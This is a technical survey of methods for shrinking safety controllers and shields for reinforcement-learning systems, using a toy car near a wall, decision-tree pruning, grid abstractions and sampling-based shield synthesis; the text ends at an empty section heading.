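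Even the exact safety controller only permits the car to reach the wall and does not ensure that it will, because it also permits the car to stand still forever. Simplifying a controller can remove the option of reaching the target. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that permits two actions in a state, one that returns to the same state and one that moves on. If determinisation keeps only the action that returns, the system never reaches its target.

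One suggested solution is to compute the original controller so that it permits only actions that make progress towards the target. Any non-empty subset of those actions also makes progress, so simplifying the controller keeps the guarantee. The drawback is that the original controller has to forbid detours that would have been acceptable.

A deadline has a similar effect. It turns the liveness requirement "reach the wall eventually" into the safety property "reach the wall within 20 steps", because missing the deadline is a bad state. The subset lemma then applies, as long as the state includes the number of steps taken. A counter from 0 to 20 increases the car's 44 states to 924. Bernet and colleagues use counters more generally to turn parity games into safety games. Their counters go up when a play visits unfavourable positions and reset when it visits more important favourable ones,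 and an overflow counts as a bad state.

Enforcing liveness, the requirement that some good event eventually happens, takes a different kind of shield when there is no deadline. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) explains that liveness is harder to enforce than safety because liveness requirements do not readily lead to controllers that permit many behaviours, and because no finite part of a run can show that the good event will never happen. The paper's shield raises the probability of actions that lead to progress, by an adjustable amount. For example, it could let a robot work freely while its battery is full and push it harder towards the charger when the battery runs low.

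A more restrictive controller may also exclude the best safe behavior, whereas the exact controller permits all safe behavior. For example, the car might earn more reward for parking closer to the wall. Starting from rest at gap 8, it can reach the wall in five steps under the exact controller. Under the 3-node rule, it can get no closer than gap 3, because it has to brake before it has gained enough speed to coast the rest of the way.

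Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems still converge under a shield, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield picks replacement actions consistently. But the agent learns the best behaviour that the shield permits, so more training cannot recover an option that a simplified shield has removed.

### Why accuracy is the wrong target

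Machine learning researchers usually judge a simplified rule by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. For a safety controller, this would be the share of state-action pairs on which the rule agrees with the exact controller. The table compares some simple rules on the 120 pairs in the car's safe region.

| Rule | Safe pairs forbidden | Unsafe pairs permitted | Pairs that match | Safe? |
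|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 62 | 0 | 58 | Yes |
| Free choice when d ≥ 6, otherwise brake | 22 | 0 | 98 | Yes |
| Free choice when d ≥ 5, otherwise brake | 17 | 3 | 100 | No |
| Permit everything | 0 | 18 | 102 | No |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 improves accuracy but permits a crash. At gap 5 and speed 2, the car may accelerate, which brings it to gap 2 at speed 3. The rule then requires it to brake, which brings it to gap 0 at speed 2, and it hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes again. The car can reach gap 5 at speed 2 from rest at gap 10 by accelerating twice and then holding its speed.

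The most accurate rule in the table permits every action, which amounts to having no controller. It scores well because most actions in the safe region are safe. Accuracy counts unsafe permissions and unnecessary prohibitions equally, but only unsafe permissions can break the guarantee. Even a controller that matches on 119 of the 120 pairs is unsafe if its one error is to permit accelerating at gap 5 and speed 2.

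Giving unsafe permissions more weight helps but does not solve the problem. If each one counts as two errors, the threshold of 6 totals 22 errors and the threshold of 5 totals 23, so the threshold of 6 wins. But in a controller with hundreds of thousands of states, a simple rule that permits one unsafe pair might restore thousands of safe ones, which would outweigh any moderate penalty. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how often an error will matter. If driving fast earns reward, a learning agent may repeatedly return to the one state where the controller wrongly lets it accelerate.

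A simplification method must therefore rule out every unsafe action first, then keep as many safe actions as it can. Ashok and colleagues distinguish their decision trees from those in machine learning, which generalise from examples and may get some of them wrong. Their tool has the full table of permitted actions and builds a tree that represents either the whole table or a safe subset of it, so the safety property carries over.

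### When the model is wrong

This argument proves safety only in the model. If the model is wrong, the exact controller may permit a crash, and a controller that permits only a subset of its actions may permit the same crash.

The first part of the proof still applies here because it does not depend on the model. Whatever the real environment does, every run under the simpler controller is also a run under the original one. Blocking actions therefore cannot cause a crash that was impossible under the original controller, provided that the simpler controller always permits at least one action.

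Blocking more actions can, however, make a crash more likely. Suppose a truck is following the car closely and the model leaves it out. At gap 5 and speed 1, the exact controller lets the car hold its speed, but the 3-node rule forces it to brake, and the truck may hit it. The exact controller also permits braking, so this crash was already possible, but the 3-node rule removes the option of avoiding it by holding speed.

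Extra prohibitions also don't provide a reliable safety margin. On the wet road, where the car may slide one unit further at each step in which it moves, the exact controller permits 84 pairs. The 3-node rule permits only 80 but is not safe there. At gap 6 and speed 2 it lets the car accelerate, and a slide can then bring the car to gap 2 at speed 3. If the car slides again while braking, it hits the wall. The rule forbids many harmless actions near the wall but still permits this acceleration, which sliding makes dangerous. A designer who wants a margin for sliding should put sliding into the model and simplify the resulting controller. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that their method needs at least an approximate model, and argue that this is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state.

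### When the controller misreads the state

Even when the model is correct, the guarantee can fail if the controller looks up the wrong state. If the car is at gap 5 and speed 2 but its sensor reports gap 6, the exact controller permits accelerating, and the car will crash. The 3-node rule also permits accelerating. It permits only actions that are safe in the reported state, but the guarantee holds only if those actions are safe in the true state.

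Scarbro and colleagues address this by permitting an action only if it is allowed in every state consistent with the sensor readings. If those states include the true one, the permitted actions are a subset of the actions safe in the true state, and the subset lemma applies again. Suppose the car's reading of the gap may be wrong by one unit. If it reads gap 6 at speed 2, the true gap is 5, 6 or 7. Accelerating is unsafe at gap 5, so the controller permits only braking and holding.

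When a sensor is imprecise, the controller can permit only the actions that are permitted in every state consistent with the reading, and there may be none. If the sensor reads gap 1 at speed 2, the true gap may be 0, where the exact controller permits no action. Permitting braking in the unsafe states avoids this problem, because braking is then permitted in every possible state and is the right action whenever the car can still avoid a crash. Some systems have no such action. For example, if a system must steer away from an obstacle that may be on the left or on the right, no single action is safe in both cases.

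Scarbro and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that uses camera images to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The system produces a set of possible positions for the aircraft instead of a single estimate. They calibrate the system on images with known positions so that the set contains the true position with a probability the user chooses. In their case study, the method made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumes perfect perception did. The calibration is valid only if the images in use resemble the calibration images, and even then the set will sometimes miss the true position, so the guarantee is no longer absolute.

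## How is a smaller controller built that never adds an unsafe action?

A controller shrinks when many states share one set of permitted actions. If the exact controller gives those states different sets, the shared set cannot match them all. It is still safe as long as every action in it is safe in all of those states.

### Permitting only what every state permits

A decision tree can follow this rule leaf by leaf:

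1. Put all the safe states in one leaf.
2. Permit in that leaf only the actions that the exact controller permits in every state there.
3. If no action is left, split the leaf with a test and go back to step 2 for each half.
4. If some actions are left, either stop or keep splitting to restore more of them.

Step 3 always terminates, because a leaf with a single safe state has at least one action. The finished tree permits an action only where the exact controller does, and every leaf has at least one action, so the tree is safe by the subset lemma and does not need separate verification.

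For the car, braking is the only action that is safe in all 40 safe states, so a single leaf keeps 40 of the 102 safe state-action pairs. Splitting that leaf on d ≥ 6 gives a 3-node rule that allows any action when the test holds and only braking otherwise, which keeps 80 pairs.

Two more tests, d ≥ 3 and v ≤ 1, give a tree with 7 nodes that keeps 92 pairs:

| Leaf | Safe states | Permitted actions | Pairs kept | Pairs lost |
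|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 6 | 20 | All three | 60 | 0 |
| d from 3 to 5, v ≤ 1 | 6 | All three | 18 | 0 |
| d from 3 to 5, v ≥ 2 | 6 | Brake | 6 | 3 |
| d ≤ 2 | 8 | Brake | 8 | 7 |

Under the 3-node rule, a car at rest at gap 5 is stuck. The extra pairs let it accelerate, hold, accelerate and then brake twice, which parks it at the wall. A car at rest at gap 2 is still stuck.

A greedy program, which adds one test at a time, can miss this tree. After d ≥ 6, the tests d ≥ 3 and v ≤ 1 restore pairs only when used together. The program would instead separate speed 0 from the other speeds, which restores 6 pairs, and then separate gap 0 at that speed, which restores 5 more. It would end with 7 nodes and 91 pairs. The difference is one pair here, but it could be much larger in a controller with many variables.

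Standard machine-learning software labels a leaf by majority vote, which would be unsafe for a shield. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) give the example of a leaf with ten states. All ten permit one action, eight permit a second and one permits a third. A majority vote would permit the first two, although the second is unsafe in two states. Ashok and colleagues permit only the first, which they call "pure" because every state in the leaf permits it.

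### Cutting back an exact tree

*SOS* describes an extension of Uppaal Stratego, a tool that computes a safe controller and then uses reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour within it. The extension can make the safe controller smaller in two ways.

One is a minimum split size, k, below which the program does not split a group of states, even if their permitted sets differ. The first test in the car's exact tree leaves 20 safe states near the wall, so setting k = 21 stops the splitting there and produces the 3-node tree. If k is too large, a leaf may have no pure action. This cannot happen to the car, because braking is safe in every safe state, but it can happen to a robot that must steer left in some states and right in others. The program can detect such a leaf as soon as it creates one, so the finished controller has none.

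The other way, safe pruning, starts from the finished exact tree. In each round, the program looks at every test that leads directly to two leaves. If the leaves share any actions, it replaces the test and both leaves with one leaf that permits only the shared actions. Otherwise, the test stays. Every action in a merged leaf was already safe in both of the leaves it replaced, so pruning also never adds an unsafe action.

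On the car's 17-node tree, with the speeds tested in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, pruning goes as follows:

| Rounds of pruning | Nodes | Safe pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 102 |
| 1 | 11 | 92 |
| 2 | 7 | 86 |
| 3 | 5 | 86 |
| 4 | 3 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 40 |

The third round loses no pairs, because it merges two leaves that both permit only braking. With 7 nodes, however, the pruned tree keeps 86 pairs, while the tree in the previous table keeps 92. Pruning can only remove tests from the exact tree, not replace them with better ones. Near the wall, the exact tree tests each speed separately, whereas the tree in the table groups speeds 0 and 1 together.

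Ashok and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance on a cruise control that should follow the vehicle in front closely without coming too near. They reduced the safe controller, used the tool to learn the best behaviour it still permits, and stored that behaviour as a tree with one action per state. The table gives the size of this tree and the total distance to the vehicle in front over a run, where a lower total is better.

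| Minimum split size | Rounds of pruning | Nodes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,929 | 3,030 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 90 | 1 | 1,323 | 3,741 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,023 | 14,061 |

The first row loses nothing, because a minimum split size of 2 lets the tree grow until every leaf is uniform. The next row has 29% fewer nodes and a 15% greater distance. Raising the minimum split size from 90 (fourth row) to 100 (last row) removes 300 nodes and almost quadruples the distance. A plausible cause is that the larger setting removed an action the car needs to catch up. All six controllers are safe, so a safety check would not reveal the problem, and a designer has to test how well the system performs at each setting.

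These node counts are also a poor guide to the size of the shield, because they measure the behaviour learned under it, which can be simple even if the shield is complicated.

On a heating system for two rooms, some simplification seemed to lower the cost. The uncut controller led to a tree of 543 nodes with a cost of 2,096, while a minimum split size of 250 and one round of pruning led to 265 nodes with a cost of 2,071. Ashok and colleagues suggest that a less permissive controller helps by leaving the learning algorithm fewer options to search. But the costs vary irregularly with the settings, so a difference of about 1% may be chance. With three rounds of pruning, the cost rose above 3,100 at every split size they tried.

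Newer tools have moved away from these two settings. In the Uppaal family, Brorholt and colleagues merge only cells that have the same set of permitted actions, so the smaller controller keeps every permitted action. Kinská and colleagues' dtControl 2+ε lets the user set a fidelity threshold.

### Keeping one action per state

Safe pruning has to build the large exact tree before it can shrink it. *dtControl* avoids this by discarding actions while the tree grows, and it goes as far as possible by keeping only one action per state. Its method, MaxFreq, favours actions that many states have in common:

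1. Count how many states in the current group permit each action.
2. Give each state the permitted action with the highest count.
3. If all states in the group now have the same action, make the group a leaf.
4. Otherwise, choose the test that best separates the actions, split the group and start again from step 1 in each half.

Recounting the actions in each half can change a state's action if a different one is more common in that half. For the car, the exact controller permits braking in all 40 safe states, so every state gets braking and the tree is a single leaf. The tree is safe by construction because each state keeps an action that the exact controller permits there.

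How a program chooses the action matters more than the fact that it keeps only one. The table compares the exact tree with trees that keep one action, chosen by MaxFreq, by a fixed rule that always takes the smallest magnitude, or at random. All the trees use single-variable tests.

| Controller | Exact tree | Smallest action | Random action | MaxFreq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 253 | 111 | 531 | 11 |
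| Helicopter | 6,347 | 1,353 | 454,587 | 229 |
| Heating, ten rooms | 17,297 | 5,407 | 42,155 | 7 |
| Traffic | 12,573 | 1,379 | Timed out | 195 |
| Truck with trailer | 338,389 | 190,833 | Timed out | 43,195 |

Choosing among the permitted actions at random in each state makes the helicopter's tree about 70 times larger than the exact controller's tree. Neighbouring states that had the same permitted set now have different actions, so the tree needs extra tests to separate them. Discarding permitted actions therefore shrinks a controller only if the remaining actions form a simple pattern.

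The ten-room heating controller shows how simple that pattern can be. Only two of the rooms have heaters. MaxFreq's tree has three tests and turns each heater on when the temperature in one particular room is at most 20.625 degrees, so the building needs temperature sensors in two rooms instead of ten. The exact controller permits an average of two actions per state and the tree keeps one, which is half of the permitted pairs.

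A controller that permits only one action per state is useful for running the system by itself, but it is useless as a shield for a learning agent, because the agent has nothing left to choose. Any good behaviour then comes from the controller rather than the agent.

### Choices that fit together

*Low-Complexity Switching Controllers for Safety using Symbolic Models* (Girard, 2012) used this freedom of choice before *dtControl* did. Its method starts with the whole state space as one region and looks for a single action that is safe in every safe state of the region. If one exists, the region becomes a leaf with that action. If not, the method splits the region into two parts of similar size and tries again on each.

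In Girard's example, a controller must keep two rooms of a building between 20 and 22 degrees using one heater. The exact controller is a grid of about a million points, and the method reduces it to a tree with 27 nodes. In much of the grid, the heater can safely be either on or off. The boundary between "on" and "off" can therefore go anywhere in that area, so a few straight cuts are enough.

The method also allows any action in unsafe states. This does not reduce safety if the system starts in a safe state, but the tree no longer records which states are safe. Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage*, consider this a weakness because an engineer needs to know where it is safe to start the system. They change the method so that states without a safe action keep the label "no input".

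Girard's method considers one region at a time, so it misses savings that depend on several regions. Suppose the first test in a tree leads to two copies of a second test, giving four leaves, and each number below stands for an action. The leaves permit {1, 5} and {3, 4} in one copy, and {1, 2} and {0, 3} in the other. The two leaves in each copy have no action in common, so Girard's method has to keep all four leaves and pick an action for each. If it picks 5 and 4 in the first copy and 1 and 3 in the second, nothing can be simplified. If it picks 1 and 3 in both, the copies become identical, so the first test can be removed and the tree shrinks to one test with two leaves.

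Of the 16 possible combinations of actions in this example, only one gives that reduction. Zapreev and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-complete for controllers stored as binary decision diagrams, so their practical methods use rules of thumb. One method looks for a small set of actions that covers all the safe states, ranks those actions by how many states permit them, and gives each state the highest-ranked action it permits. Another divides the space into regions as Girard does, but uses this ranking to choose when a region has several safe actions. The second method usually gave the smallest files in their tests. The best results were up to about 85% smaller than with Girard's approach.

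Another approach replaces most of the controller with a formula. A search program evolves formulas that map a state to an action and keeps the one that gives a permitted action in the most states. This formula alone is not guaranteed to be safe, so the program checks it in every safe state and stores a correct action for each state where it fails. The formula and stored actions together are as safe as the original table, but building them requires having the whole table first.

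Binary decision diagrams store identical parts only once, which can make them small enough that no actions need to be discarded. In *dtControl*'s tests on the truck with a trailer, a diagram that keeps every permitted action has 10,574 nodes, about a quarter of the 43,195 in MaxFreq's tree, which keeps only one action per state. However, the diagram is harder to read, and in most of the other cases MaxFreq's tree was at least ten times smaller.

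Like determinised trees, the determinised diagrams leave an agent no choice of action. A technique from optimisation offers a way to shrink a diagram while keeping several actions per state. *DD-suite* (2026) describes restricted decision diagrams, in which each path from top to bottom represents one solution to a problem. The program builds the diagram with one layer per variable and limits the number of nodes in each layer. When a layer exceeds the limit, the program discards the nodes that seem least likely to lead to good solutions. The remaining paths are a subset of the original ones, so the diagram never contains a false solution.

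For a shield, the variables would be the parts of the state followed by the action, so each path would represent one permitted state-action pair. Discarding nodes could then only remove permitted pairs, never add an unsafe one. But a shield must stay non-blocking, whereas an optimiser needs only one good path to survive. A restricted diagram would therefore have to be checked for states with no permitted action, which the backwards elimination would then repair.

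### A short program as a shield

Trees and tables suit systems with few distinct actions, but many machines take a number as their command, such as the force to apply to a wheel. For such machines, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) present Aegis in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*. Aegis generates a shield, a few lines of code that monitor the neural network controlling the machine and override commands that seem dangerous.

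One example is a pendulum that stands in for a Segway. It starts with a tilt of at most 20 degrees and a tilting speed of at most 20 degrees per second, and both must stay below 30. The shield computes a cautious command by adding −1.913 times the tilt to 0.989 times the tilting speed. It lets the network's command through if that command is within 0.22 of the cautious one, and otherwise sends the cautious command.

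Aegis finds these numbers in four steps:

1. It changes the state and the command slightly, measures how the system responds, and builds a linear model from the results.
2. It uses a standard method from control theory to compute a first version of the cautious rule.
3. It computes the set of starting states from which the rule keeps the model safe forever. If this set leaves out any state in which the system may start, it adjusts the rule and repeats the step.
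4. It runs the system with different thresholds, looking for one with no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

The third step proves that the cautious rule is safe in the linear model if it chooses every command. There is no such proof for the complete shield, which allows any command within 0.22 of the cautious one. Whether those commands are safe depends on this threshold, which Aegis sets by testing. The construction therefore does not guarantee safety, although Shi and colleagues say their shields ensure it at all times.

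Suppose the toy car's cautious rule is always to brake, and the commands are −1 for braking, 0 for holding and 1 for accelerating. A threshold below 1 permits only braking, but a threshold of 1 also permits holding in every state, including at gap 0 and speed 1, where it causes a crash. A single threshold for all states can permit more actions far from the wall than close to it only if the cautious rule changes with the distance.

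Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, two self-driving cars and a column of four vehicles. Without a shield, the networks broke the safety rules in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs, each 5,000 steps long. With Aegis, there were no violations. When the researchers replaced the chosen threshold with a random one, there were 117 violations per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield. Shi and colleagues note that an intervention puts the system on a different path, which can lead to dangers the network would not have met by itself.

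In a comparison with Aegis, an earlier method called VRL also eliminated all violations. VRL predicts the next state and uses a polynomial to check whether it lies in a region from which a fallback rule is provably safe. This check is slower, but it comes with a proof that holds as long as the model is right. The figures are averages over the eight systems.

| | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
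| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Aegis intervened less often on all eight systems, but nearly two thirds of the total difference came from one version of the pole on a cart, where interventions fell from 1,941 to 1,133. For the column of vehicles, they fell only from 18 to 17. Both shields intervened rarely, given that 1,000 runs contain five million steps. Even so, the systems took an average of 23.6 steps to settle with Aegis, compared with 13.3 for the networks alone and 25.1 for the shields alone.

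The simple program also limits what a designer can require, because the safe states must form a region without holes or dents, described by linear limits that all apply at once. The designer can require the system to stay within 2 metres of the centre line, but not to avoid a pillar in the middle of the room, since the pillar would leave a hole in the safe region.

### Calling the shield only where the agent can go wrong

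Once an agent has finished training, a designer can leave the shield as it is and run it less often. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) look for the situations in which a trained neural network always chooses a safe action, and switch the shield off there. They simplify the map of where the shield is needed and leave the shield's permitted actions unchanged.

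Suppose a trained agent accelerates at gaps of 5 or more and brakes at smaller gaps. Its only unsafe choices in the car's safe region are at gap 5 with speed 2 or 3, so the shield only needs to run in those two states. A simpler rule is to run it whenever the gap is 5. The shield then also runs at speeds 0 and 1, where it isn't needed, but it allows the agent to accelerate there, so the car's behavior doesn't change.

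This map must never mark an unsafe region as safe. It may mark a safe region as unsafe, which wastes some computing time but, unlike a simplified shield, does not reduce the agent's permitted actions.

The method of Corsi and colleagues has five steps:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which of them are safe.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the network behaves safely in each region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, it marks the region as unsafe.
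3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones, which may take in some safe inputs.
4. A solver simplifies the logical formula that describes these regions.
5. At each step, the system checks whether the current input is in an unsafe region, and runs the shield only if it is.

The third step matters because one task had about 60,000 unsafe regions, and searching them all at every control step could use up much of the time saved. Merging the regions needs no new proof because it only enlarges the area marked unsafe. The smaller controller is therefore safe by construction once the verifier has finished, provided that the shield itself is safe and the designer has encoded the requirements correctly.

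The verifier finds dangers that testing misses. Corsi and colleagues selected the five best of more than 250 agents trained to cross a flat area while avoiding obstacles. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but for each one the verifier found inputs that would lead it to choose an unsafe action.

A shield that ran at every step overrode only 5% to 11% of these agents' actions, so most of its checks were unnecessary. The table shows how much the partial shield saves across five agents in each task. Overhead is the running time divided by the running time without a shield.

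| Task | Overhead, full shield | Overhead, partial shield | Time the partial shield is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a flat area | 31–40× | 13–22× | 29–45% |
| Robot navigating without a map | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1–62% |

The overheads are high partly because the test shields check 1,000 logical formulas, so the relative savings are more informative. They range from 41% to 65% in the first task and from 21% to 71% in the second. The savings depend heavily on the agent, since an agent with many unsafe regions needs the shield most of the time. These figures exclude the fourth step, the simplified formula, because it ran slightly slower than the list of regions it was meant to replace.

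The guarantee is weaker in the second task because Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the sampling program, which can show only that a region is probably safe. In the first task, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent. The proof covers only the network that was verified, so any further training requires repeating the verification before the partial shield can be trusted again.

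## What does a coarser description of the state cost?

The methods so far compute the exact controller and then simplify it. That order does not work for a real car, because its gap and speed can take any value in a range and no program can list infinitely many states. Designers instead divide the states into a finite number of cells and compute a controller that treats all states in a cell alike. Such a controller can forbid safe actions even before a method such as CAAP compresses it by merging cells.

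### Computing a controller on cells

A model whose states are cells is called an abstraction, and it is sound if it includes everything the real system can do. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a construction in which one cell leads to another under an action if some state in the first can reach some state in the second. This overestimates the possible outcomes, because a single state can usually reach only some of the cells that its own cell leads to. The controller has to guard against all of them, so it can rule out safe actions.

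The elimination that finds the safe region works the same way on cells. It starts with the cells that contain no bad state and removes cells until each one left has an action that is sure to lead to a remaining cell. On the real system, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state and permits every action that is sure to lead from that cell to a remaining one.

The same paper proves that a controller that is safe on the cells is also safe on the real system's states. To see why, suppose the real system is in a safe cell and takes a permitted action. A sound abstraction lists the cell containing the next state among the possible next cells. The controller permits the action only if all of those cells are safe, so the system is in a safe cell again. Safe cells contain no bad states, and the controller permits at least one action in each, so the system can continue forever without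 reaching a bad state.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give the general theory behind this. An action may be available in a cell only if it is available in all the cell's states, and every real transition must have a matching transition between cells. They prove that such a relation between states and cells is necessary and sufficient for a controller that needs to know only the current cell. Under older theories, the finished controller could need the exact state and a copy of the whole abstraction, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

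### Coarse grids and fine grids

The toy car shows how many permitted actions are lost with a coarse grid. The table groups neighbouring gaps into cells, starting from gap 0, and keeps the four speeds separate. The "computed on cells" column counts the state-action pairs that the elimination permits. The last column counts the pairs permitted when we start from the exact controller and allow an action in a cell only if it is safe in all of that cell's safe states.

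| Gaps per cell | Cells | Smallest gap for new speed 1, 2, 3 | Pairs, computed on cells | Pairs, exact controller grouped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 1, 3, 6 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 24 | 2, 4, 8 | 90 | 98 |
| 3 | 16 | 3, 6, 9 | 78 | 98 |
| 4 | 12 | 4, 8, never | 63 | 88 |
| 6 | 8 | 6, never, never | 48 | 86 |

Computing on cells loses more permitted actions because the errors build up from step to step. With two gaps per cell, a car at gap 6 and speed 2 is not allowed to accelerate, even though it would reach gap 3 at speed 3, where it can still stop. Gap 3 shares a cell with gap 2, which is unsafe at that speed, so the elimination removes the whole cell. It then forbids every action that might lead there, including some from cells that contain only safe states.

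A grid can be so coarse that the resulting controller permits no actions. Suppose the cells record the exact gap but group all speeds together. At gap 0 or 1, the car might be moving at speed 3, and braking would not prevent a crash, so the first round removes both cells. From gap 2 or 3, braking at speed 3 leads to one of the removed cells, so the second round removes these too. After six rounds no cells are left, because the abstraction doesn't record that braking has slowed the car.

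A finer grid would help, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) computed a shield for a satellite described by six variables, using 51,450 cells and accepting a violation probability below 5%. Building the abstraction took 17 hours. For the requirement "stay safe for the next two steps", the shield could guarantee safety in 59.6% of the cells. For "stay safe forever", it found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the choice of variables caused this, since one variable records how fast the satellite's wheels spin but not in which direction.

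Some of the loss comes from overestimating which cells the system can reach. Many tools draw a box around all the states that can follow from a cell, and the box may touch cells that no state reaches. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect for fixed controllers, which have one action per state. For a car that must climb a hill, with a grid of 10,000 cells and boxes, success could be proved for 83.6% of the states from which the car does succeed. Tighter shapes raised this to 89.1%. For a unicycle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, the share was only 21.7% with 216,000 cells and boxes. Tighter shapes raised it to 22.0%, but the abstraction took 162 seconds to build instead of 9.

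Another option is to use small cells only where they matter, and *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests concentrating them near the boundary of the safe set. Peper and colleagues tested a related method that splits cells wherever the abstraction predicts a failure that the real system cannot produce. On the hill-climbing car, 77 minutes of splitting grew the grid from 400 cells to about 6,500 and raised the proven share from 8.1% to 43.0%. The uniform grid of 10,000 cells took less than a second to build, and its proven share was almost twice as large.

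### Cells that follow the motion

A change of variables can make a coarse grid usable. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, studied a ball that a player must keep bouncing. They needed 520,000 cells with height and speed as variables, because every cell was marked unsafe on coarser grids, but only 650 with energy and speed. In two other case studies, a change of variables reduced the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 and from 900 to 400.

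Energy helps because it stays constant while the ball is in the air, so in a grid of energies and speeds only the speed changes. In a grid of heights and speeds, the faster states in a cell travel further than the slower ones, so they spread over several cells. However, every cell came out unsafe in a grid of energies and heights, probably because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

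The toy car has a similar quantity, its spare distance, which is the gap minus the distance the car would cover if it braked at every step. This braking distance is 0, 0, 1 or 3 for speeds of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Braking never changes the spare distance. For example, at gap 5 and speed 3 the spare distance is 2, and braking leads to gap 3 at speed 2, where it is still 2. The single cell "spare distance at least 0" therefore contains all 40 safe states, and braking always keeps the car inside it. The grid that grouped states by gap alone needed 11 cells and permitted no actions.

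The new variables do not necessarily replace the old ones completely in every shield. When the researchers plotted both shields by height and speed, the 650-cell shield had a similar shape to the 520,000-cell one, but the two grids differ too much to compare their permissiveness exactly. Someone also has to find a suitable quantity, which is easy for a bouncing ball but may be hard for a satellite.

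### Leaving variables out

Designers can also shrink the grid by dropping variables. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping only those that matter for the safety property. Dropping a variable that only counts fuel costs loses nothing, but the car example shows that dropping speed is disastrous.

A sound abstraction allows for every value a missing variable could have, so it may block safe actions. UPPAAL COSHY, the shield-building tool that Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, instead gives each missing variable its initial value. If the toy car starts at rest and the designer leaves out speed, the tool would treat the car as always stationary. It would permit accelerating at any gap of at least 1, even when the car is one unit from the wall and moving at speed 3. Brorholt and colleagues warn that omitting a variable can make the shield unsound,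 and advise doing so only if the variable has the same value whenever the controller acts, or if it only tracks performance.

### When sampling misses a transition

The theorem requires the abstraction to contain every real transition. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bounce, no program can always decide which cells an action can reach. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues therefore estimate the transitions by simulation. They choose evenly spaced states in each cell, simulate every action from each one, and record the cells where the simulations end.

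Missing a transition causes the opposite error. An action looks safer than it is, so the controller may permit an unsafe action. Suppose a program tests each two-gap cell of the toy car only at its larger gap. In the cell with gaps 0 and 1, a car at rest at gap 1 can accelerate and end up at gap 0 without crashing, so the program permits accelerating in the whole cell. But a car at gap 0 would crash if it accelerated.

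The bouncing ball example shows how much testing matters. The table gives results for the 2023 method and for JuliaReach, a tool that guarantees safety by overestimating the set of possible outcomes. The 2023 method was tested in up to a million runs, with an agent choosing randomly among the permitted actions.

| Method | Cells | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples per variable | 900,000 | 2 minutes | Unsafe run found |
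| 4 samples per variable | 900,000 | 2 minutes | No unsafe run |
| 4 samples per variable | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | No unsafe run |
| JuliaReach, larger time step | 3.6 million | 24.5 hours | Starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach, smaller time step | 3.6 million | 41 hours | Safe by construction |

On the grid of 900,000 cells, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe controller exists. Sampling is therefore faster and works on coarser grids, but it does not guarantee safety. In a test on a voltage converter, two samples per variable gave a shield with no observed violations, but with three or four samples on the same grid, the program classified the starting state as unsafe. The first shield existed only because the program had missed transitions. It may have worked because the grid overestimates danger in other ways, which can compensate for a few missed transitions.

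UPPAAL COSHY also samples. It draws random events, such as the energy lost in a bounce, from their probability distribution, so it can easily miss rare outcomes. Users can repeat each simulation several times and then test the finished shield. For the bouncing ball, a trained agent had no unsafe run in 10,000, which gives 99% confidence that at most 0.053% of its runs are unsafe. This figure applies only to that agent, because another agent may visit other states, including one where the shield has missed a transition.

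A statistical certificate can cover the transitions themselves. Peper and colleagues estimate the chance that a state drawn at random has a transition that the program has not yet seen. The estimate uses the number of transitions seen exactly once, because many one-off sightings suggest that others remain unseen. If c of N samples are such one-off sightings, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen share is at most

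c/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N).

If 12 transitions appear only once in 10,000 samples, the bound is 9.35% with 95% confidence. Bringing it below 1% with 99% confidence took more than 19 million samples for the unicycle. Even then, the certificate allows rare transitions to be missing, and a learning agent may repeatedly return to a state where one is missing.

### When a neural network chooses the cells

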